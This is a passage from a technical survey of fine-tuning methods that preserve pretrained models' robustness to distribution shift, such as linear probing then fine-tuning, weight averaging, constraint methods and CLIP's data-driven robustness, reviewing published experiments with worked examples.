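Pretraining made a large difference, since networks trained from scratch performed close to chance. Full fine-tuning lost most of that advantage when the digit was a perfect or nearly perfect predictor. Probing kept far more of it, but the probe also used the shortcut. When the digits always matched the photographs in training, its accuracy was 95.1% with matching test digits and 77.0% with random ones. Probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so the 18-point difference comes from how the probe's weights use them.

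Fine-tuning after the probe improved accuracy on random digits by five points when 95% of training images agreed with the digit, but slightly reduced it when 99% or 100% did. Trivedi and colleagues therefore tried to make the probe itself less dependent on simple features, for example by perturbing the representations during probing to maximize the probe's uncertainty. Starting LP-FT from such probes raised accuracy on random digits by at least two points. On real datasets, the benefits ranged from negligible on Living-17 to noticeable on CIFAR-10.

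### Why a probed head protects the features

The linear theory leaves out almost everything about a modern network. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend it with the *neural tangent kernel*, which describes how a small training step on one input changes a network's output on another. If the head is a matrix $V$ and fine-tuning is short, the representation of an input $x$ changes by approximately

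$$\Delta\phi(x)=\eta\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,V^\top\delta_i .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label of training example $i$ and the network's predicted probabilities. The kernel $K(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly a training step on $x_i$ affects the representation of $x$. For a linear network, it is proportional to $x\cdot x_i$, which is zero for perpendicular inputs. The formula therefore reproduces the result that features outside the training span stay fixed. In a deep network, the kernel is rarely exactly zero, which fits the finding that the features of unfamiliar Living-17 images moved almost as far as those of familiar ones.

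Probing before fine-tuning reduces the change in features in two ways. First, the probed head already predicts well, so each $\delta_i$ is small. Second, its weights are much larger. On RTE, a dataset about whether one passage implies another, the size of the head was 0.78 at random initialization and 31 after probing. The head $V$ appears once in the change in features and twice in the resulting change in class scores, so a larger head can improve the scores by the same amount with a smaller change in features.

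In the one-feature example, a head of 3 was harmful because the task was to predict a number, and tripling the correct head triples the prediction. But tripling a good classifier's head only makes its predictions more confident.

Tomihari and Sato scaled RoBERTa's head up or down before fine-tuning, and larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. The drawback of larger heads is overconfidence. On RTE, the largest gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 64 percentage points after LP-FT and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing all the scores by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points. The kernel formula is an approximation for a single pass of training. Anguita and colleagues contrast such theories with their own, which also covers training that substantially changes which features a network uses.

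Longer training matters most when the task requires a feature that pretraining did not supply. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. A linear probe gives the existing features the wrong weights, because it uses them to make up for the missing one. Fine-tuning then distorts the old features as it corrects those weights and learns the new feature. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features, LP-FT did well at first, then got worse on test data and ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT only delays the problem in this setting.

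Training the head much faster than the earlier layers avoided it. In the one-feature example, a head that starts from zero and learns 100 times as fast as $b_1$ ends at 0.995 instead of 0.79. On Living-17, however, Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT worked better than a higher learning rate for the head. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that LP-FT often reduces the accuracy of large pretrained Vision Transformers when training images are scarce.

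### CLIP at matched learning rates

A higher learning rate can by itself make fine-tuning change a network more. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) controlled for this by comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices, at the same four learning rates. The study trained CLIP on satellite images or pet breeds, with five runs of each combination, and then measured zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the original CLIP scored 60.2%.

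| Average over four learning rates | Accuracy on the trained task | Zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, full fine-tuning | 99.0% | 11.3% |
| Satellite images, LoRA | 96.6% | 45.1% |
| Pets, full fine-tuning | 88.9% | 8.5% |
| Pets, LoRA | 70.8% | 58.0% |

The pet averages overstate LoRA's ability to preserve CLIP's pretrained capabilities. At the lowest learning rate, LoRA reached only 19% on pets, so it preserved CLIP's zero-shot accuracy mainly by learning very little. A fairer comparison uses each method's best learning rate for pets. At those rates, LoRA scored 91.9% on pets and 51.9% on CIFAR-100, while full fine-tuning scored 91.2% and 5.0%.

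However, LoRA and full fine-tuning can change a network by different amounts at the same learning rate. Tomihari and Sato show that in a linear network, LoRA's early effect through the features is approximately that of full fine-tuning multiplied by a constant that depends on LoRA's settings. In their RoBERTa experiments, this effect was hundreds of times smaller with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Xia's results therefore show that LoRA can learn a task with much less damage, but not that it would do less damage than full fine-tuning for the same amount of change. Xia's study did not include linear probing, which would have left the image network untouched.

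A collapse in zero-shot accuracy also doesn't prove that the network has lost the features. The zero-shot classifier uses text vectors matched to the original image representation, so it can fail when that representation shifts. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch after fine-tuning classifiers on images in a new visual style, using only some of the classes the classifiers had already been trained to recognize. In one case, accuracy on the left-out classes fell from about 23% to 3%. But when they classified images by the nearest class average in the new representation, the left-out classes were usually easier to recognize than before fine-tuning. Accuracy had dropped mainly because the final layer now scored the fine-tuned classes too high, and adding a constant to the other classes' scores recovered most of the loss.

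Those left-out classes appeared in the same style as the fine-tuning images, so features that improved for the fine-tuning classes could also help with the left-out ones. The shifts that Kumar's team studied mostly kept the classes and changed the style or the subtype. Some of the accuracy lost under those shifts may also come from the head rather than the features. Refitting the head on a few out-of-distribution images would show how much.

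## Fine-tuning methods that preserve pretrained robustness

Fitting a linear probe before fine-tuning limits feature distortion by giving the network a good head to start from. Other methods train the whole network but tie it to its pretrained state by averaging its new weights with its old ones, keeping its pretraining objective, limiting how far its weights or outputs move, or discouraging it from using features it did not use before. Researchers mostly test these methods on CLIP, whose zero-shot classifier does unusually well on shifted images but tends to lose part of that advantage in plain fine-tuning.

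### Averaging old and new weights

The best-known method is WiSE-FT, from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. It first fine-tunes CLIP in the ordinary way, which turns the zero-shot weights $\theta_0$ into new weights $\theta_1$. It then averages the two sets, weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the zero-shot model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.5$ when nothing is known about the task. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original.

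*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for CLIP and for SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model. Shifted accuracy here is the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch.

| | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, shifted | SigLIP 2, ImageNet | SigLIP 2, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 78.5% | 71.8% |
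| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 82.8% | 60.5% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 84.8% | 72.8% |

The averaged network does better than the other two on both measures. The last two CLIP rows come from separate papers, so the fine-tuned network in the second row may not be the one used in the average.

*Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) average the weights of several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with different training settings. The simplest soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the network that has the highest validation accuracy and adds each of the others only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

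### Why an average can beat both networks

In the simplest case, only the final layer is fine-tuned, so averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned heads is the same as averaging their scores. Suppose a drawing gets a margin of $+2$ from the zero-shot head and $-1$ from the fine-tuned head, while a photograph gets $-1$ and $+2$. Each head misclassifies one image, but at $\alpha=0.5$ both images have a margin of $+0.5$. The average classifies both correctly because the heads make different mistakes and each has a larger margin when it is right than when it is wrong. Experiments by Wortsman and colleagues suggest that averaging helps in the linear case mainly because the heads' predictions are complementary in this way.

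When all the layers change, averaging weights no longer averages scores. For two unrelated networks, it typically gives accuracy no better than random weights. Averaging works for WiSE-FT because accuracy stays high along the straight line from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, a property called *linear mode connectivity*. A fine-tuning method can break this property. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that averaging its fine-tuned weights with the zero-shot weights did not always improve both kinds of accuracy, possibly because its weights had left the low-loss region that conventionally fine-tuned weights share. Connectivity explains why averaging does little harm, but it does not explain why the averaged network can be better than both of the originals.

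*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) gives an example in which the pretrained model uses two core features and four spurious ones, while the fine-tuned model uses one core feature and six spurious ones. Every feature helps in-distribution, so the fine-tuned model performs better because it uses seven features rather than six. The pretrained model performs better out of distribution, where the spurious features are misleading.

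A simplified calculation shows how their average can do better still. Let each core feature add 1 to the correct class's score, and let each spurious feature add independent noise of variance 1 after the shift. The ratio of signal to noise is $2/\sqrt4=1$ for the pretrained model and $1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$ for the fine-tuned one. At $\alpha=0.25$, the average has

$$\frac{0.75\times2+0.25\times1}{\sqrt{0.75^2\times4+0.25^2\times6}}\approx1.08.$$

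The core features add up while the unrelated spurious features partly cancel. At $\alpha=0.5$ the ratio is only 0.95, so the benefit depends on the mix. It would also shrink if both models relied on the same shortcuts.

This calculation also averages scores, whereas WiSE-FT averages weights. Morelli and colleagues compared representations using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical geometry. After plain fine-tuning, the network's similarity to the original CLIP was 0.40. Averaging the two networks' representations raised it to 0.67, and averaging their weights raised it to 0.83. Averaging weights thus undoes more of the change than averaging representations, which suggests that it partly reverses feature distortion. The similarity scores do not establish that this is why accuracy rises. Wortsman and colleagues leave open the exact shape of the loss between the two networks' weights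 and how error on the target data relates to error under shift.

### Keeping the pretraining objective

Plain fine-tuning drops CLIP's image-text matching task and trains a classifier on class labels. Fine-tune Like You Pretrain (FLYP), which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the matching task. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a duck" and continues to train both the image network and the text network. For a batch of $B$ images with vectors $u_i$ and captions with vectors $v_i$, the loss is

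$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

In the comparison by Morelli and colleagues, FLYP reached 82.6% on ImageNet and 60.6% on the shifted sets, about 1.5 points above plain fine-tuning on each. FLYP keeps CLIP's objective but replaces its training data, so the captions now name only 1,000 classes. The loss does not stop the network from forgetting how to distinguish things that ImageNet does not label.

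### Limiting how far the weights or outputs move

A direct way to stay near the pretrained model is to add the penalty $\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, a method called L2-SP. The trainable projected gradient method (TPGM) uses a hard limit instead. After an update, it pulls each layer back to within a distance $\gamma$ of its pretrained weights:

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta_0+\min\!\left(1,\frac{\gamma}{\|\theta-\theta_0\|}\right)(\theta-\theta_0).$$

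TPGM learns a separate $\gamma$ for each layer from validation data, so some layers can move further from their pretrained weights than others. Selective projection decay (SPD), a later method from the same group, pulls a layer back toward its pretrained weights only when its recent changes have not consistently reduced the loss.

Distance in weights is an imperfect guide to changes in behavior. In a network that computes $vb\,x$, doubling $b$ and halving $v$ moves the weights a long way and leaves every prediction the same. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore penalize changes in the network's outputs, an approach called *function-space regularization*. With $f_0$ for the original CLIP classifier and $\tilde x_i$ for a randomly distorted copy of training image $x_i$, they minimize

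$$\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_i\big|f_\theta(\tilde x_i)-f_0(\tilde x_i)\big|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

The second term keeps the outputs close to CLIP's on distorted images. It resembles knowledge distillation, which *TRACER* (2026) describes as aligning a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its zero-shot teacher. The third term makes the network produce similar outputs for an image and its distorted copy.

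On CLIP ViT-B/32, a small Vision Transformer, plain fine-tuning lowered average shifted accuracy from 49.8% to 45.4%, while the full method raised it to 52.2% and had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the methods compared, 79.0%. But the third term alone brought shifted accuracy to 48.5%. That term does not use the original CLIP, so nearly half of the full method's improvement over plain fine-tuning was achievable without preserving anything from pretraining. The distorted copies are also photographs, so matching CLIP's outputs on them does not guarantee matching its outputs on sketches.

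### Reweighting the features CLIP already uses

SAE-FT, from Morelli and colleagues, limits which features may change. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the representation $r$ has 512 numbers and the dictionary has 2,048 directions, of which each image may use 16:

$$s=\mathrm{TopK}(W_e r),\qquad r\approx W_d s.$$

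Many of these directions correspond to recognizable concepts, such as "ladder". The researchers train the autoencoder on the original CLIP's representations of the training images, which requires no labels, and then freeze it. During fine-tuning they compare each image's old and new representations, $r^0$ and $r$, and its old and new feature values, $s^0$ and $s$. The method adds two penalties to the usual loss:

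$$\lambda_{\text{resid}}\big\|(r-r^0)-W_d(s-s^0)\big\|^2+\frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{2048}\sum_{k:\,s^0_k=0}|s_k|.$$

The first penalty discourages changes that the autoencoder's dictionary cannot express, and the second discourages activating features that were inactive for that image in the original CLIP. Neither directly penalizes strengthening or weakening the features that were already active. For example, CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, and its "schooner" feature was more active than its "pirate ship" feature. After fine-tuning, both features were still active, but "pirate ship" was the stronger one. The fine-tuned classifier runs without the autoencoder.

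SAE-FT reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 64.6% on the shifted sets. A plain penalty on $\|r-r^0\|^2$, with no dictionary, reached 82.8% and 64.5%, so Morelli and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to limiting overall change in the representation. Keeping the same dictionary features active was also a poor predictor of robustness. The features active before and after fine-tuning overlapped by 78% for SAE-FT, 67% for the plain penalty and 43% for WiSE-FT, but the three methods' accuracies on the shifted sets were within 0.2 points of one another.

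The dictionary helped more on iWildCam, where models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras and the shifted test set comes from cameras in new places. The score is macro-F1, which penalizes both missed animals and false detections and gives every species equal weight. On the new cameras, zero-shot CLIP scored 11.0, plain fine-tuning 35.6, the plain penalty 34.7 and SAE-FT 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs. Staying close to CLIP is less useful when CLIP is poor at the task to begin with, and reweighting leaves more room to adapt.

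### The methods under one protocol

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with several of these methods, using the same prompts, image processing and training schedule for each. They used these methods as baselines for their own, which mainly targets deliberate attacks on the classifier.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R | Eight other datasets | Combined average | ImageNet-A |
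|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.35% | 55.58% | 59.31% | 57.44% | 32.69% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.86% | 55.98% | 57.21% | 56.59% | 22.47% |
| WiSE-FT | 70.20% | 56.06% | 60.40% | 58.05% | 32.60% |
| FLYP | 72.15% | 56.27% | 54.37% | 55.32% | 30.06% |
| TPGM | 74.13% | 56.90% | 58.23% | 57.56% | 32.38% |
| SPD | 73.68% | 56.59% | 58.01% | 57.53% | 32.07% |

Chopra and colleagues label the combined average as out-of-distribution accuracy, but only half of it comes from shifted versions of ImageNet. The other half comes from eight datasets with different classes, such as car models and flowers, which test whether the network still works as a zero-shot classifier. (For WiSE-FT and SPD, the published combined averages differ by about 0.2 points from the average of the two columns.) WiSE-FT leads on the combined average because of these eight datasets. On the three shifted sets alone,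 TPGM leads with a gain of 0.92 points over plain fine-tuning, while WiSE-FT gains the least, at 0.08 points. Chopra and colleagues give no margins of error for these accuracies, so the ranking deserves little confidence.

The three-set average also hides large changes that cancel out. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 7.3 points and lowered it on the renditions in ImageNet-R by 8.0. It also lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by 10 points, a loss that WiSE-FT and TPGM almost entirely avoided. Their benefit is therefore much clearer on some shifts than on others, and could look negligible or substantial depending on the test sets chosen. The benefit also depends on the network. With CLIP ViT-B/16, which divides images into smaller patches, the three-set average was 60.4% after plain fine-tuning, 65.5% with TPGM and 66.6% with WiSE-FT.

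### How much depends on tuning

Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in training settings could greatly alter a fine-tuned model's robustness, and that in-distribution accuracy did not show which settings were best. For example, larger learning rates could improve accuracy on the target data but greatly reduce it under distribution shift.

The published baselines vary accordingly. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the papers by Morelli, Chopra and Yuan all report 81.3% on ImageNet for plain fine-tuning, and 59.4% or 59.5% on the four shifted sets for the zero-shot model. But the average shifted accuracy they report for plain fine-tuning is 59.1% in Morelli's paper, 54.5% in Chopra's and 54.1% in Yuan's. A method that scored 60% would look like a marginal improvement over plain fine-tuning in Morelli's paper and a large one in the other two.

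A method's settings also affect its accuracy. Strengthening SAE-FT's penalties lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.2% to 82.5% and raised accuracy under distribution shift from 64.3% to 64.7%. That 0.4-point gain is twice the gap between SAE-FT and WiSE-FT. Doubling the number of active dictionary features to 32 without adjusting the penalties reduced ImageNet-R accuracy from 78.5% to 72.0%.

WiSE-FT's low ImageNet score in the ViT-B/32 comparison probably has a similar cause. Chopra and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original size and WiSE-FT moved them by 8%. The distance WiSE-FT moves the weights is proportional to $\alpha$, so if both figures describe the same fine-tuned network, $\alpha$ was about $0.08/0.38\approx0.21$, far below the recommended 0.5. They chose settings using in-distribution validation data, but that alone is unlikely to explain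 the choice of an average that scores 4.7 points below plain fine-tuning. Comparing whole curves of ImageNet accuracy against shifted accuracy would be fairer than comparing one point from each method.

### Strengthening simplicity bias during fine-tuning

The methods so far preserve the pretrained model without identifying which of its features are simple. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) instead changed the strength of CLIP's bias toward simple functions and measured the effect on accuracy.

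In CLIP's ResNets, one study replaced the activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother version. A parameter $\beta$ equals 1 for the original function, and smaller values give smoother ones. In the Vision Transformer, the study multiplied the scale of the normalization layers by $\gamma_s$, where a value below 1 favors simpler functions. It then blended only the coarse or only the fine detail of one image into another and measured how much the class score changed. It defined simplicity bias as the sensitivity to coarse detail divided by the sensitivity to fine detail. In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.9 raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.01.

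Chang and colleagues conclude that a stronger bias can help both in and out of distribution. On iWildCam, they report relative gains of 4.8% to 9.9% in the mean of the in-distribution and out-of-distribution macro-F1 scores.

| | Original, in-distribution | Original, shifted | Best setting | Best, in-distribution | Best, shifted | Gain in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.5 | 27.4 | Stronger bias | 46.2 | 27.0 | 4.8% |
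| ResNet-101 | 44.4 | 27.5 | Stronger bias | 48.0 | 30.9 | 9.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 45.8 | 24.7 | Weaker bias | 46.9 | 26.6 | 4.1% |

Only the ResNet-101 clearly fits the conclusion. The ResNet-50's best setting slightly lowered its shifted score, and the Vision Transformer did best with a *weaker* bias. (Chang and colleagues report its gain as 4.8%, but the gain calculated from the scores is 4.1%.) The Vision Transformer's shifted score also rose by about two points at every other setting tested, whether the bias was stronger or weaker, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of simplicity. The results were more consistent on CIFAR-10 and its two replications, where all three networks had their best average with a stronger bias, though the relative gains were only 0.3% to 1.4%.

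A stronger bias toward simple functions should help if pretraining has made useful features simple. A network that starts with an easily used feature for an animal's shape can fit the labels by relying on it, and the stronger bias would make the network less likely to add fine-grained cues specific to the training cameras. If pretraining has instead made the scenery the simplest feature, a stronger bias should reduce accuracy under distribution shift.

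But other explanations fit at least as well. Smoother functions may simply overfit less, with or without pretraining. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, provide some support for this. They follow a network's output along the straight line between two inputs, fit a polynomial $\sum_k c_kT_k$ to it, where $T_k$ is a standard polynomial of degree $k$, and penalize

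$$\sum_k k\,|c_k|,$$

which is large when the output bends a lot. The penalty improved generalization in fine-tuned image-text models, but also in text classification and reinforcement learning, so its benefit is not specific to what CLIP learned in pretraining.

Chang and colleagues favor the explanation that the bias matches the task. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and contain little fine detail, whereas telling animals apart in camera photographs may require more of it. Their measure defines simplicity by the detail in the image rather than by how easily a classifier can read a feature from the representation. Every network in the study started from CLIP, so a useful control would be to make the same adjustments to networks with random starting weights. An equal benefit there would count against the explanation based on pretraining.

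### Natural shifts and worst groups

High accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch does not imply high worst-group accuracy. These datasets differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, and accuracy is usually averaged over all their images, whereas worst-group accuracy measures the effect of one known shortcut. A network could gain several points on sketches because it kept CLIP's ability to recognize drawings, and still misclassify a duck in a forest as a landbird.

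FMOW, the satellite dataset, comes closer to a worst-group test because its score under distribution shift is the accuracy in the worst region. Morelli and colleagues measured 40.2% for plain fine-tuning, 40.3% for WiSE-FT at $\alpha=0.5$, and 42.8% for both SAE-FT and the plain penalty on representations. But a low score doesn't show that the network relied on a misleading cue, since the region's buildings may just look unfamiliar.

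Staying close to a pretrained model also preserves the shortcuts it uses. When WiSE-FT averages the weights of a zero-shot and a fine-tuned linear head for two classes, it can correct an error that only one head makes, but it cannot correct one that they share. For example, if the zero-shot head gives a waterbird on land a margin of $-1$ and the fine-tuned head gives it $-2$, every average of the two is negative. Deep Feature Reweighting can correct a shared error because it fits the head to group-balanced data.

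## Tracing CLIP's robustness to its training data

Methods such as WiSE-FT try to preserve zero-shot CLIP's advantage on shifted images. CLIP learned from far more images than earlier classifiers, from different sources, with captions instead of class labels and a different loss, and it classifies using text. Experiments that vary these factors one at a time suggest that the advantage comes mainly from the source of the images. It is less clear whether those images weaken shortcuts or simply cover more kinds of pictures.

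### Robustness beyond accuracy

As a formula, effective robustness is a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy $\beta$ that its ImageNet accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ood}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{id}}(f)\big),\qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b.$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to baseline models, usually ones trained only on ImageNet.

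For example, suppose $w=1$ and $b=-\ln 3$, so the shift divides a baseline model's odds of being correct by three. The predicted accuracy on the shifted images is then 50% for a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, and 75% for a model with 90%. If model A scores 75% on ImageNet and 65% on the shifted images, its effective robustness is 15 points. If model B scores 90% and 76%, its effective robustness is 1 point, even though B is more accurate on both sets.

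The measure depends on baseline models falling close to a line. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and found that the models often did. After they transformed the accuracies with a function much like the logit, a linear fit between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance. On CIFAR-10, training on as little as 1% of the images shifted models along the same line, and even nearest-neighbor classifiers followed it.

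The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy has exceptions. In tumor detection, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on tissue from an unfamiliar hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative, and that shortcuts can contribute to this. The effect of pretraining also varies by dataset. Miller and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 and satellite images, ImageNet-pretrained models followed the same trend line as models trained from scratch. On the animal photographs of iWildCam, the pretrained models followed a clearly higher line, meaning they had higher out-of-distribution accuracy at the same in-distribution accuracy.

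Before CLIP, little had moved ImageNet models off the line that predicts accuracy under distribution shift from ImageNet accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.2. Extra data helped much more on ImageNet-R, a dataset of artworks and other renditions, with gains of up to 29 points.

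### How CLIP departed from the line

Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on seven datasets with natural distribution shifts by up to 75%. They then used the ImageNet training set to fit a logistic regression to the best CLIP model's frozen features. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4% but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted datasets. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

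Almost all the effective robustness disappeared, although the representation had not changed, so CLIP's advantage depends on its final layer as well as its features. The probe fitted to 16 images per class was already less robust than the zero-shot classifier, though the two were equally accurate on ImageNet. CLIP's advantage shrank further as the number of images grew.

Some of CLIP's zero-shot advantage comes from its ability to rename classes. An ImageNet classifier has no "person" class, so to recognize people in one video dataset it has to combine its scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing class names to suit each test set added 5 points of effective robustness on average, with most of the gain on a few sets.

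### Ruling out the other causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

| Possible cause | Held fixed | Varied | Change in effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Source of the images | Size of a random subset | None |
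| Language in training | ImageNet photographs and image network | Captions or class labels | Little or none |
| Contrastive loss | ImageNet photographs | Standard training or image-only contrastive methods | Little or none |
| Text prompts | One trained CLIP model | Wording, templates and synonyms | No more than random guessing can produce |
| Source of the images | CLIP training | ImageNet photographs or a broader Flickr collection | Large gain with the broader collection |

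The evidence on the number of images came from earlier experiments. In one, cutting ImageNet's training set by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 unchanged. This does not rule out an effect in datasets larger than ImageNet. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) later provided evidence at larger sizes. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION, a public web collection, followed the same trends when tested on changes in pose, color, background and other visual factors.

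Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions to isolate the effect of language. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they used the original web addresses to recover titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 training images. About 94% of the texts in the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contain the name of the class. Some also mention the scenery. For example, a picture of a male duck is titled "Reflected Duck" and has tags including "lake" and "water".

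A CLIP model trained on the captions in ImageNet-Captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while a classifier with the same kind of image network, trained on the class labels, reached 48.7%. Both fell near the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Starting with OpenAI's trained text network raised CLIP's accuracy but not its effective robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions.

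Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the broader images but removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a Vision Transformer on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of the same picture, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although it had no language model.

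This test also helps explain the result with the frozen features. Radford and colleagues removed most of CLIP's robustness when they fitted a new final layer to ImageNet, whereas Fang and colleagues trained their classifier's final layer on YFCC images. Robustness may therefore depend on the data used to train the final layer as well as the data used to train the representation.

The YFCC test cannot rule out the contrastive loss as the source of CLIP's robustness, because SimCLR is also contrastive. Two other results can, because models trained on ImageNet with several image-only contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness, as did models trained on ImageNet-Captions with CLIP's image-text loss.

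The prompt experiments exposed a weakness in effective robustness as a measure. Across more than a hundred combinations of templates and class names, some prompts raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Random guessing has the same effect. In the earlier illustration, a model that scores 90% without shift and 75% under shift lies on the line. If it guesses at random among 1,000 classes half the time, its scores fall to about 45% and 37.5%. The line predicts 21% under shift for a model that scores 45% without it, so the half-random model appears to gain 16 points of effective robustness.

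Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to its "more diverse" training distribution. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the distribution matters than that its diversity is the reason, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in scenes, styles, camera angles and class balance, and the researchers did not vary these separately.

### Mixing sources dilutes the best one

If diversity alone produced robustness, training on a mixture of sources should produce a more robust model than training on any one of them. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with six collections of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on each.

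No source was best on every test set. Models trained on any of the six fell on the same line on ImageNet-V2, but Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R.

Nguyen and colleagues then combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. The line for this mixture fell between the lines for the two sources. The same was true when they used all 30 million pairs, and varying the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the class scores of two separately trained models gave the same line as training one model on an equal mixture. A developer could therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on the combined data.

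A simple model explains the dilution. Suppose two classes differ along a direction $\theta$ in the training data, $\theta_1$ in the in-distribution test data and $\theta_2$ in the shifted test data. When the test sets are equally noisy, the slope of the accuracy line approaches

$$\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)},$$

where each cosine measures how well the training direction matches a test direction. The number of training examples cancels out, as it seems to in the experiments. For example, if one source has cosines of 0.4 with the shifted data and 0.8 with the in-distribution data, its slope is 0.5. If another has 0.6 with both, its slope is 1. When the sources contribute equally, their mixture has a slope of

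$$\frac{0.4+0.6}{0.8+0.6}\approx0.71.$$

In this model, mixing two sources can only average their directions. It cannot produce a feature that neither source would produce alone, so the model does not rule out gains from better-designed combinations.

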